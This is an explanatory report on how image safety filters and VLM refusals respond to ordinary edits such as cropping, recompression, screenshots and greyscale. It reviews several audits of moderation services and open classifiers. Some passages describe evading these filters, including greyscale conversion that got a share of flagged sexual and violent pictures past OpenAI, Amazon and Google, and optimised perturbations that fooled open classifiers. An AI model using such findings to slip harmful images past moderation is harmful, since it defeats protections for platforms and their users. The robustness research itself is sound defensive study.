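# Do image safety filters survive ordinary photo editing, compression and re-photography?

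## How safety filters read a picture, and what ordinary edits change

An image safety filter is software that decides whether a picture is sexual, violent, hateful, already banned or machine-made, or whether a chatbot should refuse to work with it. Social networks run filters on uploads, companies that sell image generators run them on what their models produce, and chatbot makers train something similar into the chatbot itself. Before a picture reaches a filter, people have often cropped it or taken a screenshot of it, or a messaging app has shrunk it. People and apps make these ordinary edits for reasons unrelated to any filter, and the content stays recognisable to a human viewer. But the edits change the numbers the filter receives as input, which can change its decision.

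### Four kinds of filter

A safety classifier is a model that scores a picture for one or more kinds of harmful content. OpenAI's moderation service takes text, a picture or both, and returns an overall flag plus a score between 0 and 1 for each category. In the company's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* describes a service that rates likelihood in five categories from "very unlikely" to "very likely", without a numerical score. ShieldGemma 2, an open model from Google, takes a picture and a written policy. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* defines its output as the probability of a "Yes" or "No" answer to whether the picture violates that policy.

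Edits matter only for the categories a classifier covers in pictures, so it helps to find out which those are first. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists sexual content, violence and self-harm as categories that work on pictures, and marks hate and harassment as text only. A picture sent without text scores 0 for hate whatever it shows, so cropping or filtering it cannot change that score.

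A vision-language model (VLM) takes pictures and text and answers in text. A refusal is an answer that declines the request, and an over-refusal is one that declines a harmless request. Whether the model refuses depends on the wording of the request as well as on the picture. The refusal usually comes as prose without a score, so a tester has to read the answer to tell whether the model refused. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for its Claude models, rules out processing explicit images that violate the company's usage policy.

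Hash matching checks a picture against a list of banned pictures. The software computes a perceptual hash, a short code derived from a picture's appearance so that similar pictures get similar codes, and reports a match if the code is close enough to that of a banned picture. It does not analyse what the picture shows, so it can find only pictures already on the list.

The last kind, the AI-image detector, returns a verdict or score on whether a generative model made a picture. Much of its evidence is in traces too faint for people to see, so an edit can erase them while leaving the content intact. General chatbots are no replacement for these detectors, and Anthropic states that Claude cannot determine whether a picture is AI-generated.

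### From phone to verdict

A 4,000-by-3,000-pixel phone photo of a cyclist's bleeding knee could plausibly fall near the edge of a violence category, because OpenAI's definition of violence includes physical injury. The phone saves the photo as a JPEG, a format that keeps files small by discarding detail people hardly notice.

The cyclist then posts the knee photograph. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes how networks such as Facebook, WeChat and Weibo usually process a picture. The network converts the format, shrinks the picture if it exceeds a limit (2,048 pixels in the paper's example), applies enhancement filters and saves the result as JPEG again, at a quality setting that differs between networks. The description relies on a 2016 study of Facebook, so the details may have changed. A 2,048-pixel limit would reduce the cyclist's photograph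 to 2,048 × 1,536 pixels, about a quarter of its original pixel count.

The filter then resizes the picture again. ShieldGemma 2, for example, is a filter that Google trained from Gemma 3, a small general-purpose VLM. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), that model's vision encoder (the part that turns pixels into numbers the language model can use) accepts only squares of 896 × 896 pixels. Squeezing a 4:3 photograph into a square makes everything in it a quarter narrower relative to its height. The report says resizing can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. To address this, Gemma 3 can cut the picture into several crops and enlarge each one, but developers can switch this off for speed.

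The encoder cuts the square into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3 then averages these patches down to a 16 × 16 grid of 256 tokens, which the language model receives as its picture. Each token covers roughly 250 × 188 pixels of the phone's original file. A wound 400 pixels wide in that file is about 205 pixels wide in the network's copy and 90 in the model's input, where it spans fewer than two tokens.

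The model computes its score from the tokens. The operator compares the score with a threshold, above which the filter treats a picture as unsafe. According to AWS's *ModerationLabel* reference page, Amazon's cloud image moderation service returns labels with at least 50 percent confidence by default. Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) argue in *ShieldGemma 2* that operators need to set the threshold themselves, since a lower one catches more harmful pictures but also flags more harmless ones.

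Input sizes vary a great deal between current models. The table gives the knee photograph's input size for several of them, both straight from the phone and after passing through the network. The limits come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation, and the Claude figures use the resizing rule that Anthropic publishes as code.

| Model and setting | Patch size in pixels | Phone's file, 4,000 × 3,000 | Network's copy, 2,048 × 1,536 |
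|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 14 × 14 | squeezed to 896 × 896 | squeezed to 896 × 896 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | 32 × 32 | shrunk to roughly 1,830 wide | shrunk to roughly 1,830 wide |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 32 × 32 | full size, 11,750 patches | full size, 3,072 patches |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 28 × 28 | shrunk to roughly 2,210 wide | full size, 4,070 patches |

The network's shrinking makes little difference to the final size for ShieldGemma 2, but it removes almost three quarters of the patches for GPT-6 Astra at its default setting. Google's models use a token budget instead. Google's *Media resolution* lists about 1,120 tokens per picture for Gemini 4 by default, 280 at the low setting and 2,240 at the highest. The open Gemma 4 models keep a picture's proportions, and the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists five possible limits from 70 to 1,120 tokens.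 An operator who picks a lower token setting therefore changes every picture before the model receives it. Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions* suggests 640 × 480 pixels for SafeSearch and advises customers to shrink larger pictures to about that size where possible, but warns that going smaller can lower accuracy.

*Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a picture's size alone changes a model's answers. It took 1,200 pairs of pictures and questions and shrank each picture to 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer edge. GPT-4o answered 42.3% correctly at the smallest size and 56.7% at the largest. Accuracy did not always rise steadily with size. Qwen2.5-VL, an open Chinese model, scored 60.7% at 1,008 pixels, 58.6% at 1,120 and 60.9% at 1,232. These are old models and the questions concern things like charts, counting and reading text, so the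 percentages are weak evidence about safety verdicts today. But a modest resize that no viewer would mind can probably also turn a right safety verdict into a wrong one, or the reverse.

### What each edit does to the pixels

A crop deletes pixels at the edges of the file and leaves the rest unchanged, but it changes much more of the model's input. If the cyclist trims the sides of the network's copy to make a 1,536 × 1,536 square, ShieldGemma 2's encoder still receives 896 × 896 pixels, so the wound grows from 90 pixels wide to 120, with no change in height, and lands on different patches. The crop may also remove the bicycle, the best clue that this was a fall and not an assault.

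Colour changes leave every pixel in place but alter its values. Software normally stores a pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A warm filter that multiplies red by 1.2 would turn a value of 230 into 276, which is over the maximum, so the software stores 255. A neighbouring pixel with a red value of 215 would become 258, so it is also stored as 255. Turning the filter down afterwards will not restore the difference between the two. Brightness and contrast adjustments can lose detail in the same way, in the shadows as well as the highlights.

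Recompression means saving an already compressed picture again. JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine checks. The amount of each pattern is its coefficient. To save space, the software divides every coefficient by a step size and stores the result rounded to the nearest whole number. Software that opens the picture multiplies the stored number by the step size. Lower quality settings use larger steps.

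If a coefficient is 37 and the step is 16, the division gives 2.31, the file stores 2, and the viewer restores 32. If an app then saves the picture again with a step of 24, it divides 32 by 24, gets 1.33, and stores 1, which the viewer restores as 24. After two saves, the pattern has lost about a third of its strength.

A coefficient's final value depends on earlier saves as well as the last one. If the app had started from the untouched 37, it would have divided by 24 to get 1.54, stored 2 and restored 48. Two copies of one photograph, both last saved at the same setting, can therefore differ by a factor of two in this coefficient because one was saved earlier at a different setting. At a step of 24, any coefficient below 12 becomes 0. Saving again at the same step changes almost nothing, since 32 divided by 16 is exactly 2. But a crop or resize between saves usually shifts the picture against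 the 8 × 8 grid, and the rounding then starts over on new coefficients.

Compression causes two problems for AI-image detectors. Its rounding step removes fine patterns first, and these are often the traces that detectors depend on. It also creates edges between 8 × 8 blocks, which Li, Tao and colleagues point out can look like the traces of a generative model. Compression can affect VLMs too. Anthropic warns that compression artifacts can hurt Claude's performance, especially after repeated compression, but gives no rate.

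A screenshot records a photograph scaled to fit the phone's display, along with whatever else is on the screen, such as the clock, buttons, a caption or someone's comment. On an upright phone with a screen of 1,080 × 2,340 pixels, the knee photograph fills the width but only 810 pixels of the height, about 35% of the area. If a filter squeezes the whole screenshot into an 896 × 896 square, the photograph becomes a band 310 pixels high and occupies about 89 of the 256 tokens. The interface takes up the rest. A filter that keeps the screenshot's proportions avoids this distortion, but the photograph still takes up the same share of the picture. Many phones save screenshots without discarding any data, which is mostly harmless but preserves the damage from earlier JPEG saves, now at a new scale and out of line with the grid that caused it.

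Screenshots also lose metadata, the information stored in the file alongside the pixels, such as the camera model, time, place and sometimes a signed record of where the picture came from. Losing these details doesn't affect the chatbots, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic passes metadata to its models, but a platform that reads origin labels before it runs any model loses the label. Phones also often record a picture's orientation in the metadata and leave the pixels as the sensor delivered them. If an app strips the metadata without rotating the pixels, the picture ends up sideways, and both companies list rotated pictures among the inputs their models may misread.

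Re-photography, which means photographing or scanning a picture shown on a screen, projected or printed, changes nearly everything about the image at once. The most recognisable sign is moiré, the wavy bands that appear when a camera's pixel grid meets a screen's. If the screen's pixels fall on the sensor at a spacing p and the camera's pixels have a spacing q, the bands repeat every p × q ÷ |p − q|. If p is 10% larger than q, the bands repeat every 11 camera pixels, and if it is 1% larger, they repeat every 101. Because the bands can be far wider than a pixel, shrinking the picture for the model may not remove them. Tilting the phone makes the spacing vary across the frame, which bends the bands.

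Re-photographing an image also changes its brightness, shape, colour and texture. Glare from a window turns parts of the image plain white. A camera held at an angle turns the rectangle into a lopsided four-sided shape, with one side of the scene larger than the other. Colours shift because the screen mixes its own red, green and blue, and the camera then estimates the colour of the lighting. A printed copy has ink dots and paper texture instead of a pixel grid. Finally, the phone sharpens the photo and usually compresses it.

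### Why borderline pictures flip

A verdict flip is a change in the filter's decision between a picture and its edited copy. The flip rate is the share of pictures with a given first verdict whose verdict flips after an edit, so every edit has two of them:

Flip rate, unsafe to safe = pictures flagged before the edit and passed after it ÷ all pictures flagged before the edit

Flip rate, safe to unsafe = pictures passed before the edit and flagged after it ÷ all pictures passed before the edit

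For hash matching, "match" takes the place of "unsafe", and for AI-image detectors "machine-made" does.

Combining the two rates hides how often flagged pictures get through after an edit. If a filter flags 200 of 10,000 pictures, an edit might let 30 of those 200 pass (15%) and cause the filter to flag 49 of the other 9,800 (0.5%). Only 79 verdicts would change overall, or 0.79%. The smaller rate also matters, because it accounts for more of the changed verdicts than the larger one, and each new flag affects someone whose picture had passed before the edit.

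A flip may also correct a wrong verdict, so testers need a human label to tell whether the edit introduced an error or fixed one. VLMs' answers can vary from one run to the next even without an edit, so a careful test submits the unedited picture more than once to measure how often the verdict flips anyway.

Whether an edit flips a picture from flagged to passing depends heavily on the picture's original score. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and an edit lowers scores by 0.08. A picture at 0.55 drops to 0.47 and passes, while one at 0.92 drops to 0.84 and is still flagged. Only flagged pictures that began between 0.50 and 0.58 are at risk, so the flip rate depends nearly as much on the mix of pictures in the test as on the filter. Almost any classifier will look steady on a test set full of blatant material. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would keep the picture at 0.55 flagged after the edit,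 but it would also flag more harmless pictures, and a picture at 0.45 would now pass after the same edit.

Real edits do not lower every score by the same amount, and the shifts can be much larger than 0.08. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) shows two neighbouring video frames that a viewer cannot tell apart. A leading classifier of the time scored one at 27% for "fox" and the other at 63%, so a 50% threshold would detect the fox in only one of them. The network is a decade old and the frames were chosen as an illustration, so they show that such jumps happen but not how often.

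Matching also depends on a threshold. Zheng and colleagues treated two pictures as copies if the distance between their features, the lists of numbers a neural network computed from them, fell below a threshold. In one of their examples, a picture and its compressed copy were about as far apart as two different pictures, so no threshold could have sorted both pairs correctly. Unlike these features, perceptual hashes generally don't come from a trained network, but matching them also requires a threshold.

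Thresholds can also become outdated when the model that produces the scores changes. OpenAI says it will keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. If an operator scores an original before an upgrade and an edited copy after it, any difference may come from the upgrade rather than the edit.

An accidental failure is a wrong verdict caused by an ordinary edit, such as a crop to fit a profile picture or the compression a messaging app applies to every image. Deliberate evasion is an edit someone chose because it changes the filter's verdict.

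## Three commercial moderation services tested on altered pictures

*Old Tricks, New Models*, an audit published in July 2026, has the most detailed public figures on how commercial safety classifiers handle altered pictures. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) sent about 600,000 queries to OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch, and counted how often a picture that a service had flagged passed after they altered it.

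Developers use all three services over the internet, without running a model themselves. OpenAI built its service on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. The company's June 2026 information sheet still describes the September 2024 version of the service. Amazon and Google disclose too little about their systems to compare the designs. OpenAI's service is free within its usage limits, so a small site may well choose it as its first filter.

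The audit is mostly about deliberate evasion. The researchers made seven alterations that need no knowledge of the service being tested, and they treat each one as an attack. But one of them, conversion to greyscale, is clearly also an ordinary edit. People do it for style, and it happens to any colour picture printed on a black-and-white printer.

### How the audit counted flips

The researchers sent each service the clean pictures and used its answers as the baseline. They then took only the pictures that the service had flagged and counted how many passed after alteration. They call the resulting rate the "attack success rate", which is the same as the unsafe-to-safe flip rate.

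They chose this baseline over the human labels in public datasets because some of those labels are wrong and because a dataset may define "unsafe" differently from a company's policy. This separates robustness from accuracy, since a picture the service originally missed cannot count as a flip. But corrections also count as successful attacks, for example when OpenAI wrongly flags a harmless meme as violent and then passes the greyscale version. This is less of a problem for pornographic pictures, where nearly every flip should be a real error.

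Only OpenAI returns a yes-or-no flag, so the researchers constructed one for Amazon and Google. They counted a picture as unsafe at Amazon if the service returned any moderation label, and at Google if at least one category came back as "likely" or "very likely". *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) listed Amazon labels ranging from sexual activity to swimwear and revealing clothes. If the current service still has such mild labels, a nude picture could lose its explicit label in greyscale, keep a milder one and still count as flagged. A site that blocks only pictures with explicit labels might then see more flips than the audit found.

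The Amazon result also depends on the minimum confidence required to return a label. Alecci and colleagues do not report the setting they used, though the AWS default is 50 percent.

### What greyscale did

The researchers compared the three services on 1,000 pornographic pictures drawn at random from LSPD, a research collection of more than 500,000 images. They tested only OpenAI's service on two other collections, because running everything on all three would have cost too much. One was UnsafeBench, a benchmark of 10,146 pictures in 11 categories. They kept the 3,010 pictures in its sexual, violence and self-harm categories, which OpenAI's service can score in pictures. The other was Hateful Memes, a set of 11,605 memes from Meta, which they sent as pictures without separate transcripts of the captions.

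The table shows the greyscale results. The counts in the third column follow from the published percentages.

| Service and pictures | Flagged before the edit | Of those, passed in greyscale | Flip rate, unsafe to safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, pornographic pictures | 912 of 1,000 | 38 | 4.17% |
| Amazon, pornographic pictures | 962 of 1,000 | 17 | 1.77% |
| Google, pornographic pictures | 985 of 1,000 | 11 | 1.12% |
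| OpenAI, UnsafeBench | 704 of 3,010 | 115 | 16.34% |
| OpenAI, Hateful Memes | 1,337 of 11,605 | 182 | 13.61% |

The rates for pornography are low, but the samples are too small to justify two decimal places. The 95% ranges are roughly 3.1 to 5.7% for OpenAI, 1.1 to 2.8% for Amazon and 0.6 to 2.0% for Google. The gap between Amazon and Google could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's higher rate probably isn't due to chance, but it may have more to do with where OpenAI sets its threshold than with how well its model works on pictures without colour.

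The five greyscale rates are based on 4,900 altered pictures in total, far fewer than the figure of 600,000 queries might suggest. The researchers tried several of the other alterations at many strengths, which multiplied the queries.

For pornography, the unedited pictures that a service misses are a bigger problem than the ones it misses only after conversion to greyscale. OpenAI's service passed 88 of the 1,000 unedited pictures, and converting them to greyscale added 38 misses. If a site received 100,000 pornographic uploads and 2% were greyscale copies of colour originals, the service would miss about 8,800 at the audit's rates even without the conversion, which would add about 76. The UnsafeBench result is more worrying, because greyscale removed about one in six flags there.

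The other six alterations also got some flagged pictures past every service while leaving the content recognisable. Alecci and colleagues conclude that a platform should combine several checks rather than rely on any one of these services. That advice seems right, but the evidence for it comes mostly from those six alterations. A flip rate of 1 to 4% for greyscale pornography would not be enough to support the claim in the paper's subtitle that simple transformations "break" modern moderation.

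### Why the rate differs so much between datasets

OpenAI's greyscale flip rate was about four times as high on UnsafeBench as on the pornographic pictures. One possible reason is that a larger share of the flagged UnsafeBench pictures scored just above the threshold, since OpenAI flagged only 23% of the UnsafeBench pictures, compared with 91% of the pornographic ones.

The counts give this idea some support. Greyscale flipped the verdict on 38 of the 1,000 pornographic pictures and 115 of the 3,010 UnsafeBench pictures, which is 3.8% of each set. But 874 of the pornographic pictures (87%) kept their flag, compared with 589 of the UnsafeBench pictures (20%), so flipped verdicts made up a much smaller share of the flagged pictures in the pornographic set.

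The comparison between services supports the same conclusion. All three received the same 1,000 pornographic pictures, so differences in content cannot explain why their rates differ. Google passed 15 of the unaltered pictures, Amazon 38 and OpenAI 88, and the greyscale flips rose in the same order, from 11 to 17 to 38. We would expect this if scores spread fairly smoothly across the threshold, because a service with few pictures just below it should also have few just above. But three services are a small sample, and their models presumably differ in other ways too.

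The memes fit this explanation less well. OpenAI flagged only 11.5% of them, half the UnsafeBench share. If a lower share of flags meant more borderline pictures, the memes should have had the highest flip rate, but theirs was slightly lower than UnsafeBench's. A gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it does not rule out the explanation, but it suggests that the share flagged is a poor measure of how many pictures are near the threshold. For example, in a set of 95 clearly harmless pictures and five clearly violent ones, a classifier would flag only 5%, and none would be borderline.

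The other possible reason is that some kinds of content lose more than others when the colour goes. Pillow, the image library that the researchers used, computes each grey value as

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

In greyscale, a dark red pixel of blood with values (140, 20, 20) and a brown pixel of mud with values (65, 55, 35) both become about 56. The cyclist's bleeding knee could then pass for a muddy one, whereas a naked body keeps its outline and pose. UnsafeBench's violence and self-harm pictures may include many wounds, which would make greyscale matter more there. This is a guess, because Alecci and colleagues do not break down the greyscale flips by category. They do report that flip rates averaged over all the alterations differed between UnsafeBench's three categories.

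The 2019 test offers some evidence that an edit's effect depends on what the picture shows, even when the picture is not borderline. Li and colleagues mainly studied evasion, and found ways past the detectors of all five cloud providers they tested. They dropped pictures with ambiguous verdicts, reasoning that a small change can flip a low-confidence detection without showing much about the detector. Converting the remaining pornographic pictures to greyscale had a slight effect at Google and Microsoft's Azure and none at the Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba. But Baidu and Alibaba also sold detectors for pictures of politicians, and greyscale got 20% of the flagged pictures (about 9 of 45) past Baidu's and 33% (about 16 of 49) past Alibaba's. These samples are small, the detectors are now at least seven years old, and recognising a particular face is a different task from recognising a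 wound.

OpenAI's service does not score hate in pictures, so it presumably flagged the 1,337 memes as sexual, violent or related to self-harm. The 13.61% therefore does not measure how often greyscale hides hate. Alecci and colleagues dropped the hate category from UnsafeBench for this reason, yet they kept the memes and interpret the result as a weakness in reading captions and pictures together. The data cannot support that interpretation, because the service should not have flagged a meme whose only offence is its hateful meaning.

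OpenAI's category scores would largely show whether borderline pictures or missing colour explains the UnsafeBench rate. If borderline pictures do, most of the 115 flips should be among the flagged pictures with the lowest scores. If missing colour does, some high scores should have dropped a long way. Alecci and colleagues report verdicts without scores, but they have released their experimental materials, so someone may be able to check.

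Even then, the check would take some work, because OpenAI's service does not return the threshold behind its flag, as a user points out in *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The check would be cruder for Google, because SafeSearch returns only a likelihood grade, so a picture that barely reached "likely" gets the same result as one that nearly reached "very likely".

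### What the audit did not measure

None of the seven alterations was a crop, a JPEG save, a screenshot or a re-photograph. The greyscale results are a poor guide to how the services would handle any of these. Greyscale leaves every edge and object where it was, unlike a crop or a re-photograph. A service that stops flagging 1% of its flagged pictures after greyscale conversion could stop flagging far more, or fewer, after a crop.

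Compression may even have affected the greyscale figures. Alecci and colleagues do not state which file format they used for the altered pictures. If they used JPEG, the extra save could have caused a few of the flips, rather than the missing colour. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by saving all their pictures as PNG, which discards no detail, so their test does not show how compression affects the filters.

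The audit also reports no repeat queries of unchanged pictures, so some of the flips might have happened without an edit. If 1% of the pictures that Google flagged had passed on a second try with no edit, that would account for about 10 of its 11 greyscale flips. Ordinary classifiers usually give almost the same score to the same file each time, so the real figure may be close to zero. Noise is a much less likely explanation for OpenAI's 16% on UnsafeBench, since the service would have to be very erratic. Querying each clean picture a second time would have measured this noise and added only a small fraction to the 600,000 queries.

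The researchers counted flips from unsafe to safe, but not from safe to unsafe. This hardly matters for the pornographic pictures, because few of the originals had passed. But OpenAI had passed 10,268 of the memes. If greyscale led it to flag 1.8% of those, the new flags would outnumber the 182 that disappeared, and the service would have become stricter overall.

The results also don't show whether Amazon's and Google's services would do as badly as OpenAI's on violence or self-harm, because the researchers tested those two only on pornography. Their low rates there are encouraging, but OpenAI's rate on pornography was also low before the researchers tested it on UnsafeBench.

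### Replies and other tests

As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Amazon and Google are not known to have replied publicly to the audit. After the 2019 test, Li and colleagues reported their findings to the cloud providers and received positive acknowledgements, but their paper does not describe any fixes.

No known audit tests these three services on recompressed or cropped pictures either. The closest study is *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023), which tested five commercial moderation products using metamorphic testing, a method in which the tester makes a change that should not affect the answer and checks whether it does. The researchers drew 21 rules for such changes from 5,000 real picture messages and found that altered messages easily evaded moderation. However, the study concerns toxic text inside pictures, so it provides little evidence about the moderation of nudity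 or violence.

The companies' own documents do not show how much altering a picture affects accuracy. OpenAI's information sheet for omni-moderation gives accuracy figures by category for text, but none for pictures. Google Cloud warns that reducing the file size of JPEGs and similar formats might make its vision service, which includes SafeSearch, less accurate, but does not say by how much.

The advice for another Google service, the Content Safety API, is more reassuring. This service ranks pictures for human review by how likely they are to be abusive. ROOST, an organisation that publishes open-source safety tools, says in its documentation that shrinking large pictures to about 640 × 480 pixels should not hurt performance, and it suggests light compression to keep requests small. This is compatible with Google Cloud's warning, since light compression may be harmless even if heavy compression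 is not. ROOST does not give a flip rate either.

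## Open classifiers: framing, surroundings and text in the picture

A researcher testing a commercial service can only send pictures and record the results. Anyone can download and run an open classifier, so researchers can also read its scores and map which parts of a picture raised them. Few have used this access to test crops, compression or screenshots, and much of the evidence on how open classifiers handle ordinary edits is therefore indirect.

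Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared eight classifiers, seven of them open, in *UnsafeBench*. They also built the image collection on which Alecci and colleagues later measured OpenAI's 16% greyscale flip rate.

### What UnsafeBench contains

The researchers used 158 keywords to search LAION-5B, an index of 5.85 billion pictures from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Two of them independently labelled each of the 12,932 results, and a third labelled those they disagreed on. They then removed 2,786 pictures they could not call safe or unsafe. This left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe pictures in 11 categories, ranging from sexual content and violence to deception and spam.

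The removed pictures included some that were blurry or had unreadable text. These most resemble a bad screenshot or a photograph of a screen, so results on UnsafeBench may overstate the classifiers' accuracy on such images. The labels are also unreliable. The annotators' agreement score was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Google relabelled part of the test set under its own policies for *ShieldGemma 2*, the number of pictures labelled unsafe fell sharply.

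Qu and colleagues call five of the eight classifiers conventional. Four of these use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million pictures and captions from the internet. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a small added component turns those numbers into a verdict. The fifth, NudeNet, is a smaller network trained from scratch on 160,000 labelled pictures. The other three classifiers are VLMs: LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The researchers asked each VLM about every picture in three wordings, used another language model to sort the answers into safe and unsafe, and took the majority verdict. They counted refusals as "unsafe".

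The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe pictures caught, and run from 0 to 1. GPT-4V had the best overall score at 0.71, against 0.56 for InstructBLIP and 0.55 for LLaVA. On sexual pictures, though, the CLIP-based filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion scored 0.79, about the same as LLaVA. Hateful pictures were much harder to classify, and no classifier scored above 0.53. All of these models are now old, and current VLMs would probably score higher.

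GPT-4V's overall score varied between 0.61 and 0.71 depending on how the question was worded. Anyone testing how edits affect a VLM-based classifier therefore needs to keep the question fixed, because changes in wording could easily affect the score more than the edit does.

### Random noise and large pretrained models

For each open classifier, the researchers took 500 pictures that it had judged correctly, added random noise, and counted how many it still judged correctly. The table gives the averages of three runs with different samples.

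| Classifier | Built on | Still correct with noise, real pictures | Still correct with noise, AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | CLIP | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| MultiHeaded | CLIP | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | CLIP | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| NSFW_Detector | CLIP | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| NudeNet | trained from scratch | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| InstructBLIP | VLM | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| LLaVA | VLM | 94.5% | 95.9% |

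Random noise is the part of the robustness test closest to an ordinary edit, since it resembles the grain in a photo taken in poor light. But the researchers used extremely faint noise, capped at 0.01 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, which is about 2.5 of the 255 steps in a pixel's value. By comparison, a warm filter that multiplies red by 1.2 moves a red value of 150 by 30 steps. The near-perfect scores are therefore little reason to expect the same classifiers to withstand a colour filter or heavy compression.

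LLaVA's lower score is odd, because it uses CLIP to process pictures, as do four of the classifiers that barely changed. Some of the flipped verdicts may arise later, when LLaVA writes its answer and the second model classifies it. Others may be ordinary variation between runs. Training for the task seems to help. After further training on UnsafeBench, LLaVA kept 98.6% of its correct verdicts when noise was added to held-out pictures.

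The researchers tested deliberate evasion by optimising perturbations to fool each classifier. These caused far more errors in all seven classifiers, with NudeNet affected most and the VLMs least.

Qu and colleagues attribute this ranking to pretraining. A network trained only to separate nude pictures from others can rely on any pattern that works on its training pictures, including fine textures that a tiny change disrupts. CLIP had to match pictures of almost everything to their captions, which should favour broader features such as objects and scenes. Many of its training pictures had presumably also been resized and compressed.

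This explanation is plausible, but the comparison includes only one classifier trained from scratch, NudeNet, which also differs from the others in size and design. Pretraining gave no advantage under random noise, where NudeNet still correctly classified every image it had classified correctly without the noise. Pretraining may still help with crops or JPEG compression, but UnsafeBench's robustness table covers neither.

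### How a crop changes the verdict

Suppose a 2,000 × 1,500 pixel photograph shows a swimmer at a public pool, and bare skin covers 300,000 pixels, or 10% of the frame. Cropping it to 800 × 600 pixels around the swimmer's upper body keeps 240,000 of the skin pixels, so skin now fills half the frame. The crop also removes the lane ropes and other swimmers. A classifier that associates large areas of skin with nudity could now flag this harmless picture.

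Other crops make a flag less likely. If a photograph shows a man lying on the ground with his attacker standing over him, a crop to the man alone could look like someone asleep. A crop may also remove the unsafe content, such as by cutting a nude portrait down to the face. The filter's verdict should then flip, so not every flip after a crop is an error.

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* that changing the harmless parts of a scene can cause classifiers to miss nudity. They generated new pictures instead of cropping existing ones, so their work supports the idea that surroundings affect detection but doesn't measure how often cropping changes a classifier's result.

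The evidence on false alarms is better. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three open "not safe for work" filters on three collections of harmless pictures. NSFW-CNN is a conventional image network. CLIP-classifier adds a small trained network to CLIP. CLIP-distance, the type of filter built into Stable Diffusion, measures how close a picture is to a list of unsafe concepts.

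| Filter | False alarms, 11,685 pictures without people | False alarms, 11,628 everyday scenes with people | False alarms, 11,106 web pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 10 (0.09%) | 49 (0.42%) | 68 (0.61%) |
| CLIP-classifier | 1 (0.01%) | 249 (2.14%) | 834 (7.51%) |
| CLIP-distance | 131 (1.12%) | 144 (1.24%) | 520 (4.68%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the paper's counts. The paper's printed figures for NSFW-CNN on the first two collections, 0.397% and 0.396%, do not match those counts.

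CLIP-classifier almost never flagged pictures without people, but it flagged one in 13 web pictures with people. It flagged 18.5% of the web pictures of women and 0.7% of those of men. Many of the women were eating, playing sport or posing for the camera.

All three filters raised more false alarms on the web pictures than on the everyday scenes. Leu and colleagues suggest that the web collection, which had looser entry rules, contains more suggestive pictures. Framing could be another reason, if people fill more of the frame in the web pictures. Measuring how much of each picture the person occupies could test this.

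The researchers then mapped which pixels had contributed most to the false alarms. For the two CLIP-based filters they used RISE, which hides random parts of a picture many times and records how the score changes. Almost every map for CLIP-classifier highlighted a face, usually a woman's. One highlighted a woman's face although a man beside her was showing far more skin. CLIP-distance reacted to some objects, including sausages and the holes in doughnuts. The maps for NSFW-CNN, made with a different method, highlighted mouths, hands and faces, and the researchers believe exposed skin plays a substantial part in its decisions.

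These maps suggest that the classifiers respond to more than bare skin. If CLIP-classifier relies mainly on faces, cropping a holiday photograph to a woman's head and shoulders might raise its score even though the crop removes most of the bare skin. Leu and colleagues wonder whether NSFW-CNN flags people eating because their mouths are open or because such pictures tend to be close-ups. They did not test crops and published maps for only a few examples, so the effect of a tighter frame is still a guess. RISE is fairly similar to cropping because both remove part of the picture, but RISE doesn't enlarge what is left.

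Crops can also remove a small detail that decides the verdict, such as a weapon at the edge of the frame. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) tested whether VLMs notice such details. They used an image editor to remove only the unsafe part of each unsafe picture and checked the results by hand, producing 1,510 pairs of unsafe originals and safe edits. They gave eight VLMs a written policy along with each picture. The best, a small Gemma 3 model, judged 73.0% of the pictures correctly, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o judged 63.1% correctly and caught only 39.2% of the unsafe ones.

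The most common mistake was calling both pictures in a pair safe. A filter that does this for every pair has a flip rate of zero but misclassifies half the pictures. A low flip rate is therefore a good sign only if the filter classified the originals correctly.

Which details matter also depends on the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) introduces SafeEditBench, a benchmark that alters a picture's context and tests guard models under several policies. The edits only turn harmful pictures into safe ones, because the editing tool prohibits explicit harmful content.

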